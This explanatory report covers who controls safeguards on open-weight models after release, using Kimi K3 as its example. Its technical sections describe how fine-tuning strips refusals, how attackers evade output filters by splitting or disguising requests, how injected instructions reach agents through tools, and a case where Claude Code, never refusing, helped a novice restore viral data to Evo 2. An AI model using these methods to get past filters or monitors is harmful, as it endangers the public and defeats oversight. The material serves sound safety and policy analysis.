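# Who is responsible for safeguards on open-weight AI models after release: developers, inference providers and fine-tuners

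## Who handles an open-weight model between its developer and its user?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights during training by running enormous amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusting them to improve its predictions. Using the finished model is a separate process called inference. Software converts a request into numbers, passes them through the weights, and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can do this without the developer's involvement or knowledge.

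Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer may attach conditions to the download and may withhold the training data and code, so "open-weight" implies less access than "open source" does. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access through apps and APIs, which let one program send requests to another.

This section's main example is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026 through its own platform only. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. From that day, anyone with the considerable computing resources required could run the model without dealing with Moonshot, as Graham Webster and Kevin Xu observed in *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026).

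### The parties

One company trains, runs and updates a closed model and decides who may use it. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that open weights "unbundle" that control and spread it across several organisations.

The developer controls a model's training, testing and documentation, and decides whether to release it and any later versions. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, is K3 with further training, and it scores 3.5 points higher than K3 at the same size on *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams. But a developer cannot recall copies of an earlier version that others have already downloaded.

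Most people download the model from a repository, the largest being Hugging Face. The repository decides what to display about a model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files, and whether to restrict access. It can see when a model is downloaded, but not what happens to the copy afterwards.

A modifier changes the weights, usually by fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of new data. Meditron, for instance, is a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for medicine. Modifiers often upload the result to a repository, and others then modify it again.

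An inference provider runs the model on servers it controls and sells access to it. Fireworks AI, an American company, is one of several that sell access to K3. The provider also decides what the customer gets under the model's name. Fireworks offers K3 with a context window (how much text the model can take in at once) of about a million tokens, while Featherless' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the same model with 32,000 tokens and a different numerical precision.

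A router passes a customer's request to one of several inference providers; OpenRouter is the best known. The providers often rent their processors from a cloud company. Cloudflare is both a router and a provider, according to its published list of subcontractors (Cloudflare, 2025). Its AI Gateway relays requests to Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Groq. Its Workers AI service runs models itself, and the list names CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out processors, as subcontractors for that service. Closed-model companies also rent processors. OpenAI names Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle among its cloud infrastructure suppliers.

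The product builder puts a model into an application and decides which data it can read, which tools it can use, and which actions need a person's approval. Some developer warnings are useful only to the product builder. In its launch post, Moonshot AI (2026) cautions that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends writing explicit limits into the application's instructions. Moonshot cannot check whether anyone does. The user is at the end of the chain and may also be a local operator, meaning a person or organisation that runs the model on its own hardware for its own purposes.

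The roles between developer and user have no settled names. *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, calls the developer a "model provider" and groups sites that store model files with services that run models, as "model hubs and hosting services". It says that GitHub shares files, Civitai enables inference, and Hugging Face does both. It places firms that sell models through an API partly in another class, with application developers. This grouping is awkward for assigning safeguards, because a site that only stores files receives no requests to filter. Kimi K3's licence separates the roles more usefully. Its terms for firms that sell access to inference or fine-tuning exclude products with the model embedded in them and services that merely relay requests, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights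 under custom licence*.

### Four ways of running a model

The cheapest way to start using an open-weight model is through a shared API, where many customers send requests to the same servers and pay by the token. Fireworks AI lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The customer never handles the weights, and the provider can cap use. Fireworks sets a default limit of 216,000 generated tokens a minute for models of K3's size.

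With a dedicated endpoint, the provider reserves processors for one customer but still operates them. Fireworks applies no rate limits to its dedicated K3 deployments. Some services also accept the customer's own weights, so the provider may be running a model that neither it nor the original developer has tested.

A customer can instead rent only the processors and install the weights and serving software itself. Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, documented such a run of K3 on 28 July 2026, the day after the release. It used 32 NVIDIA H100 chips in four machines, at $64 an hour, and the model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. At Fireworks' prices, $64 buys about 4.3 million tokens of output, so a light user has little financial reason to rent. Renting makes more sense for customers who use the model heavily or want more control. A customer that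 sells access from rented machines becomes an inference provider.

The fourth way is to run the model on one's own hardware, with no other firm involved once the file has arrived.

| Way of running | Who can see requests | Who can change the model | Who can add filters | Who can cut off a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API | Inference provider, any router or platform in between, product builder | Inference provider; the customer only if the provider sells fine-tuning | Inference provider, router or platform, product builder | Inference provider, router or platform |
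| Dedicated endpoint | Inference provider, any platform in between, product builder | Inference provider; the customer where it may load its own weights | Inference provider, platform, product builder | Inference provider or platform |
| Rented processors | The customer; the cloud company runs the machines but not the model | The customer | The customer | The cloud company, by ending the rental |
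| Own hardware | The local operator | The local operator | The local operator | No outside party |

The table describes what each party can technically do, which is often more than it does in practice. Fireworks must process every request it serves, but by default it keeps no record of prompts or answers for open models. Some text may stay in memory for a few minutes so that repeated requests run faster. A provider can therefore be well placed to notice misuse but have no records to review a week later.

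The main division in the table is between the dedicated endpoint and rented processors. In the rows above it, a firm other than the customer runs the model and could refuse a particular request. In the rows below it, an outside firm can at most switch off the machines, and it cannot do even that if the customer owns the hardware.

### Built-in and serving safeguards

Two kinds of safeguards protect against harmful use of a model. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights. The usual example is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines requests such as how to make a nerve agent. Serving safeguards are measures that whoever runs the model adds around it, such as filters on requests or answers, identity checks, usage logs, and account bans.

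A closed-model company can train its model to refuse harmful requests, and because every request must reach its own servers, it can also filter requests and investigate misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported the accounts. If the model had been running on the users' own computers, Anthropic would have had no requests to examine.

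Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports how often closed competitors declined tasks in a coding benchmark that includes security work. Of 80 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one, and 13 more ended in a "fallback", where the service moved the task off the requested model. Ten tasks ran into what Moonshot calls the "cyber guard" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable's single refusal may well have come from the model itself, but a fallback requires something outside the model to redirect the task. Someone who obtained Fable's weights would not get that system with them.

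When a developer releases a model's weights, the safeguards built into the model are included, though modifying the model can weaken them. The safeguards that run on the developer's servers are not included, and each new operator decides whether to build its own. Text watermarking, for example, adds a hidden statistical pattern that marks writing as machine-made. Partnership on AI noted in its guidance that developers could not embed this pattern in a language model's weights. The software that generates the text has to add it, and anyone running an open model can leave that step out. Developers can provide safety tools, as Meta does with Llama Guard, a separate model that screens for risky content, but they cannot make anyone use them.

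From 16 to 27 July 2026, K3 was in practice a closed model, and only Moonshot could filter its traffic or close an account. Moonshot can still do both for customers of its own API. For everyone else, those decisions are now made by whoever runs the copy of the model they use.

Outside operators do not always want the safeguards the developer chose. CBS News reports that after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

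### One request to Kimi K3, by two routes

K3 is demanding to run. According to its model card, it has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 16 of its 896 specialised blocks for each token. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different blocks, so all of them have to stay loaded. Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits, or half a byte, per number, and the download is 1.56 terabytes.

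Dell's copy of the model card on Hugging Face names one compatible Dell server, the XE9780 with NVIDIA B300 processors. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used open-source program for serving models, gives the minimum as eight B300s, eight of AMD's MI355X or 16 of NVIDIA's older B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for efficiency. Hyperstack's run shows that people can work around the published minimum by linking older chips.

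Suppose a logistics company has built a coding assistant for its staff, and a programmer asks it to find a bug. The assistant uses K3, which Fireworks supplies through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models.

The company's own assistant handles the request first, sending the question along with the instructions and pieces of code that the company, as product builder, has chosen to include. The request then reaches Microsoft, which provides identity, billing and governance, according to TechNode (2026). Microsoft's set-up guide for Fireworks models says that the customer sets a rate limit and that Microsoft's standard guardrail applies unless the customer selects another, though the guide's model list stops at the earlier Kimi K2.6. Microsoft can thus identify the account, and a guardrail filters the request.

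The request then goes to Fireworks, whose servers hold the weights and compute the answer. Microsoft's *FW-Kimi-K3* catalogue entry lists Moonshot as the author, Fireworks as the publisher and "Fireworks infrastructure" as the place where the model runs. Microsoft warns there that customer data will leave its systems. The answer returns to the programmer by the same path.

The request does not pass through the servers of Moonshot or Hugging Face, although Moonshot made the model and may take a share of the revenue. Fireworks may not have needed the public download. Its K3 listing dates from 19 July, eight days before Moonshot released the weights, and Moonshot had said at launch that it was working with inference partners.

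Microsoft and Fireworks AI describe their relationship differently. Microsoft's entry calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product", while Fireworks AI's *Frontier open and custom models, inside Azure* describes Fireworks as a "first-party Microsoft subprocessor" operating under Microsoft's terms. This difference matters to customers working out whom to hold accountable. Microsoft's guide clearly states that Microsoft does not evaluate the safety of models supplied this way, and that customers are solely responsible for doing so before using them.

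In August 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot was in early talks to let Microsoft, Amazon and Google run K3 themselves (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). This could shorten the chain, since Microsoft would then be the inference provider as well as the marketplace. The unresolved points included data access and the auditing of token use, so a deal might also give Moonshot some view of how customers use its model.

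If the logistics company runs the model in-house, it downloads the file from Hugging Face, loads it onto a server with eight B300s, and starts it with vLLM. The options in vLLM's published launch command control how to split the model across processors, reuse earlier computation and interpret the model's output. None of them adds a content filter. The programmer's question and the model's answer stay on the company's internal network. Hugging Face may know that an account downloaded the file, and Dell and NVIDIA know that they sold a server, but no outside firm sees the request or could refuse it.

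Analysts told Reuters that the computing costs would put most customers off doing this with K3. Smaller open-weight models need far less computing power.

Responsibility is hard to assign because different parties hold the means of preventing harm. On the Foundry route, Moonshot trained the model to refuse some requests but cannot see what users send. Microsoft can filter traffic and suspend the account, but it has not evaluated the model. Fireworks runs the weights and by default keeps no record of what they produced. The logistics company decides what the assistant can access and has been left to do the safety evaluation, although it probably knows less about the model than any of the others. On the private cluster, the company holds every control that remains after release, but it had no part in the training, and if it misuses the model, nobody else is in a position to notice.

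## Which safeguards survive the release of the weights?

Only safeguards built into the weights come with a downloaded model, and how easily they can be removed depends on what the training changed. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous questions, while newer methods try to leave it unable to answer them. The newer methods take far more effort to reverse, although in the experiments so far the computing cost less than a hundred dollars for anyone who already had the right data.

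### Why refusals come off

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a language model learns facts and skills indiscriminately, including some its developer would prefer it lacked. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that post-training only draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. A model that refuses to explain something may still have the knowledge to do so. If it does, a small amount of further training is enough to undo the refusal, because the model has nothing new to learn.

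The fine-tuning methods available in August 2025 to suppress harmful abilities and resist tampering failed after dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes, according to *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that papers proposing a defence often describe it holding against thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. But when a separate team attacks, the best defences last several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues also count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

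Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers rewarded a near-final copy of the model for complying with unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while it kept its scores on general science questions.

Safeguards can also disappear by accident. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned several models on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons or biology. Some of the models had a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up, and this defence quickly stopped working. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own documents can therefore unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards, and the firm will not find out unless it repeats the safety tests.

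Safeguards in the serving system are not part of the weights, but AISI still considers filters and monitoring tools worth releasing alongside a model, because they reduce accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misuse and give product builders safeguards they can include. They offer little protection against someone who controls the machine running the model. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may be more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It similarly warned that users who run the model themselves can circumvent the safeguards, however well they perform on that test.

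### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A short burst of fine-tuning cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varying only the data. The researchers filtered the data using a list of terms drawn from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The strict version of the filter removed any document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.42% of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

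The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public quiz on biology that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to answer without a list of options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. When given the options, they scored better than chance, and circuit breaking suppressed those answers more effectively than filtering did.

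The difference was clearer under tampering. The researchers fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected only after pretraining. Training on Wikipedia, which disabled circuit breaking, did not change the filtered models' scores.

Ten thousand steps is still not much, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such run at about $50, or ten hours on a single high-end processor. A run on a model of K3's size would cost more, since K3 uses about 15 times as many parameters for each token. Scaling in proportion gives a cost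 of hundreds of dollars, and the run would also need a much larger machine.

The data may be harder to obtain. The $50 estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable collection of text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP's deliberately harmless datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Assembling dangerous material might take more money and rarer expertise, but the relationship between the effort spent on such a collection and the ability it restores is still poorly understood. The strength of filtering therefore depends heavily on how secret the missing knowledge is.

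#### Supplying the information at run time

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence the researchers tried.

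This weakness matters more as product builders connect models to web search and document collections, because they may be restoring information that the developer filtered out. It is less certain how much this access helps an attacker. Human experts search their field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, but they know of no direct test on a large model. A filtered model may therefore read a paper well but still be poor at finding the right one.

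Filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but it has not worked reliably for general tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Cybersecurity is also difficult because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it.

#### How much filtering counts as filtering

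OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After removing the refusals from both, they found no substantial difference in biology performance, so these cuts had apparently achieved little. Casper and colleagues complain that developers' documentation often omits how much data they removed, so "we filtered the training data" could describe either light filtering like OpenAI's or the strict filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

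Filtering individual tokens out of the training data looks more promising than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested both methods on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for something dangerous. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Reversing their best filter also took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as reversing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

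#### The case of biological models

Specialised biological models are a hard case for filtering, because much of the data it removes is public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained models that predict protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, the filtered models improved almost as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

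Fine-tuning on the sequences withheld from training restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one processor and cost $47 to $79. Even without the withheld data, further training on non-viral laboratory results closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one test of viral mutations, although an unfiltered model given the same extra training still did better. These tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate the risk of harm from that skill.

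Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost of recovery rose with model size, so cost could eventually become a real obstacle. Rathi and Radford, however, found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither experiment included a model close to the size of K3.

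Coding agents may be removing the need for technical skill as well. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes a trial with Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes. Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. A person with no expertise in biology used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to train the model on the missing data in one weekend, and the agent never refused. The researchers think the danger is probably low, since other public models already outperform even the retrained Evo 2.

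### Keeping part of the model back

A model trained on filtered data lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers. Training a second, unfiltered model for trusted customers would roughly double the developer's training cost. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both versions from a single training run.

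One method adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module always learns from it, while the shared core does so only part of the time. Knowledge of virology therefore tends to collect in the module. The developer can keep the module on for approved users of its own service and delete it from the version it publishes.

The team tried this on models of up to 5 billion parameters, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language as the removable subjects. Deleting a module reduced the model's ability in that subject about as much as filtering would have, and general performance stayed close to normal. Producing five versions by filtering took five times the training computation. The modular method also worked better when the data was imperfectly sorted. When the researchers labelled only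 half the data by subject, the filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as a normal model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular model.

Roland and colleagues report that deleted abilities resist recovery about as well as filtered ones, but they tested this with a light attack of roughly half a million tokens. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as much text. Roland's team expects a more determined attacker to recover part of the ability. They also don't know whether post-training would strengthen or weaken the separation, or whether it would hold in models as large as today's leading ones. No result so far supports treating module deletion as a permanent safeguard.

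### What a model can do once it stops refusing

Because refusals are so easy to remove, testing a model as released gives little indication of what a determined user could do with it. It is more informative to remove the safeguards first and then measure what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues went further and tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss on biology with access to a web browser, and on hacking exercises in a coding environment.

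The released gpt-oss model scored zero on one set of free-response biology questions because it declined to answer. After retraining, it scored above the human expert baseline. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Overall it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models in biology. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

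OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the model. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, has since run a similar test on its Inkling models. In July 2026, its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reported that versions trained to comply with harmful requests gave no new help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber tasks and stayed comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, but the company's post gives conclusions without scores.

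Both companies mainly asked whether their model added danger beyond what people could already download. That question is reasonable for one release, but it is flawed as a standing rule because each new model raises the baseline for the next. Many small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any developer failing the test. Thinking Machines calls a finding of no advance important but insufficient, and says it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

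#### The official tests

Government evaluators have concentrated on hacking, where models have improved fast. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill. AISI also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

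The open models were also cheaper at their developers' list prices. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per simulated attack.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results on the 70 tasks | Lag | Cost of a 100-million-token attack run, open and closed | Average cost of tasks both always solved, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $46 and $85 | $6.12 and $15.17 |
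| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $1.19 and $85 | $0.28 and $12.50 |

Cheap runs do not always succeed. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. AISI bought its access from other inference providers, so its real costs may have differed from the list prices. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so its figures probably understate their performance slightly.

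Refusals barely affected the testing. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one involving reverse engineering, and the evaluators asked again.

Kimi K3 then improved on earlier open-weight models. CAISI (2026) published a joint evaluation with AISI on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a benchmark of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

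The simulated network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. The attacker also starts with access to the network. A completed run therefore shows that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access, but not that it could break into a well-run company.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so in hacking, at least, nobody needed to remove its refusals. For the American models, the evaluators had to switch off the safeguards used in the public versions. The comparison therefore measures what each model can do, and ordinary customers of the closed models would get less help than the scores suggest. An open-weight model several months behind can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

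AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same controls. It declined to predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### What a developer can still answer for

A developer can be held responsible for decisions it made before releasing the weights, such as what training data to filter, whether to withhold a module, and whether to test the model with its refusals removed. Outsiders can check much of this afterwards, because they have the weights and can repeat the fine-tuning tests. AISI ranks careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model among the most important measures for open-weight releases. For such an audit to be useful,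 the developer needs to disclose how much it filtered and how hard its testers tried to undo the safeguards, because an inference provider can learn very little from a refusal rate alone.

After release, the developer can stop offering downloads, warn users and publish a safer replacement. AISI expects halting downloads to slow a model's spread. No known method keeps refusals working in every copy, so developers could not currently meet a requirement to do so.

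Whoever fine-tunes a model is the one able to retest it afterward, and the loss of circuit breaking after training on Wikipedia suggests that they should do so even when their purpose is harmless. The product builder decides whether a model with gaps in its knowledge can search for the missing information. Safeguards applied when a model is served have to come from whoever runs it. If someone else has removed a model's refusals, an inference provider can put a filter in front of it, which restores some protection for everyone who uses the model through the provider's servers. A local operator who wants the refusals gone has no reason to add a filter.

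## What can an inference provider detect, block and record?

An inference provider normally has to read a request to answer it, so it can apply safeguards that are not built into the model's weights. These safeguards matter even when the developer has tested its model thoroughly. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that users make models more capable after release by giving them tools, linking several copies together or using more computing power for each answer. A developer cannot predict every combination, but a provider handles the requests as they arrive.

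### Screening requests and answers

The most direct control is a filter, a second and usually smaller model that reads the request, the answer or both and decides whether to let them through. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that providers can use instead of building their own. The provider gives the model a written policy and a piece of text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. The provider can change the rules by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary filter, which learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples, would need retraining.

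The flexibility reduces accuracy somewhat. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to apply several policies to each text at once and scored only if every label was right. The larger safeguard model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, and OpenAI's internal tool did so for 52.2%. Accuracy on any single policy is therefore higher than these figures. OpenAI advises that filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better on complex risks.

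Reasoning about each text also takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some OpenAI launches. To reduce this, OpenAI uses small, fast filters to pick out conversations on topics such as biology, and sends only those to the slower model. Sometimes the slower model runs while the user receives the answer, which keeps the service quick but can mean that it detects a harmful answer after the user has started reading it.

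Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of how much computing safety filters use and how much traffic they refuse. Its first system put one filter on requests and another on answers, used about 23% more computing, and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement. A probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes, checks every exchange with almost no extra computing. If the probe raises an alarm, a larger filter reads the request and answer together. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites Anthropic's estimate that the overhead is roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

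A provider of open-weight models could copy this design, because it has the weights and can read the model's internal activity. It would need a new probe for each model it serves, whereas a text filter works with any model. A router or marketplace that only relays requests cannot use a probe.

Attackers get past filters in two main ways. They scatter a harmful request through innocent material, or they have the model answer in disguised language that makes sense only when read with the request. Checking the request and answer together roughly halved the rate at which Anthropic's testers found serious vulnerabilities, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. The disguises also make the model less useful. On a test of graduate-level science, one such attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%.

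Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new designs, and nobody found a single method that got the final system to answer all eight test questions in full detail. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme did find such methods against an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. These results all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hacking would be harder to filter because attack and defence overlap.

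### When one request in a million is harmful

Because serious misuse is rare, most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless even when its accuracy score is high. For example, if a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are seriously harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 9 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

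| Illustration: one day's traffic | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests | 9 | 1 |
| 9,999,990 harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

The filter judges 99.9% of requests correctly, yet only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. Catching all ten harmful requests would add only one genuine alarm, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about content moderation, calculating that when one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections wrong. Harmful requests in the example are a thousand times rarer than that.

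How a provider should respond to an alarm depends on how much harm a false alarm does. False alarms do the least harm when the provider blocks requests automatically. One harmless request in a thousand fails, but most of those users can reword it, and nine of the ten harmful requests get no answer on that attempt. However, a determined attacker can learn from each refusal and try again.

Having people review each of the day's alarms for five minutes would take about 830 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour shifts. If the provider had to report every alarm to the authorities, the authorities would receive about 10,000 harmless requests along with the nine harmful ones, and would have to do the same sorting with less information about the customer.

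A second, more careful filter helps a great deal. Suppose it keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and clears 99% of the false ones. About eight genuine alarms and 100 false ones then remain, which would take roughly nine hours to read. This calculation assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, and they probably do not. According to the content-moderation paper, false alarms in its field are rarely innocuous and usually borderline. A vaccine researcher's question about a dangerous virus could easily trip both filters.

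Small providers face the same ratio of false alarms to seriously harmful requests, but have fewer of those requests to learn from. At 100,000 requests a day, the provider in the example would get about 100 false alarms a day and one seriously harmful request every ten days, so it would have almost no evidence of whether its filter catches such requests.

### Watching the account

A provider often needs to judge a sequence of requests rather than a single one, because a user can split a harmful project into steps that each look ordinary. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some transcripts contained harmful projects split up in this way. In others, a malicious instruction reached the agent through a tool, for example in an email it had opened.

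Given one harmful and one harmless transcript, the monitors that judged the agent's actions rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 95% of the time for split-up projects and 99% for malicious instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the messages did little better than chance on malicious instructions.

Every monitor did poorly on split-up projects when Pramod and colleagues also required an alarm to come after the agent's first harmful step and before the attacker's goal was complete. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would be too late to protect the victims, though it would still help an investigator.

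Even these results overstate how well the monitors would work in practice. A language model wrote the agents' replies and simulated their tools, and Pramod and colleagues expect real attackers to be more inventive. They also allowed the monitors a false alarm rate of up to 10%, which would be unworkable for a provider handling 10 million conversations a day because it would mean up to a million false alarms daily.

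A provider can usually examine a whole conversation without storing it, because the application resends the earlier messages with each request. Linking conversations from different days requires keeping some record, and linking several accounts requires knowing who is behind them. If an attacker splits the work among several providers, each sees only part of it.

#### Identity, limits and bans

An inference provider can check a customer's identity without reading any conversations. It can ask for only an email address and a payment card, or it can require documents. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of controls on AI systems in use, reports that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to collect identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances. Ansari distinguishes such account checks from full, bank-style know-your-customer rules, which some governments have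 considered making a legal duty. Identity rules for renting training capacity cover a few large customers, whereas an inference provider has many small ones, often programs that send requests automatically.

Identity checks deter some customers from signing up and require the provider to store sensitive documents. Attackers get around the checks by using stolen or borrowed accounts or by going through an intermediary. Fireworks, for example, may know little about a user who reaches it through Microsoft Foundry.

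Rate limits need only a running count of usage, and providers already have them for billing and to share out capacity. Anthropic allows its newest paying customers 50 requests a minute and its top standard tier 4,000, according to Ansari. OpenAI opens higher tiers to customers who have paid more, with thresholds from $5 to $1,000, so its limits depend more on spending than on trust. A limit can slow a long automated attack like those AISI tested, but it doesn't stop a person who wants one dangerous answer, and an attacker can multiply it by using several accounts.

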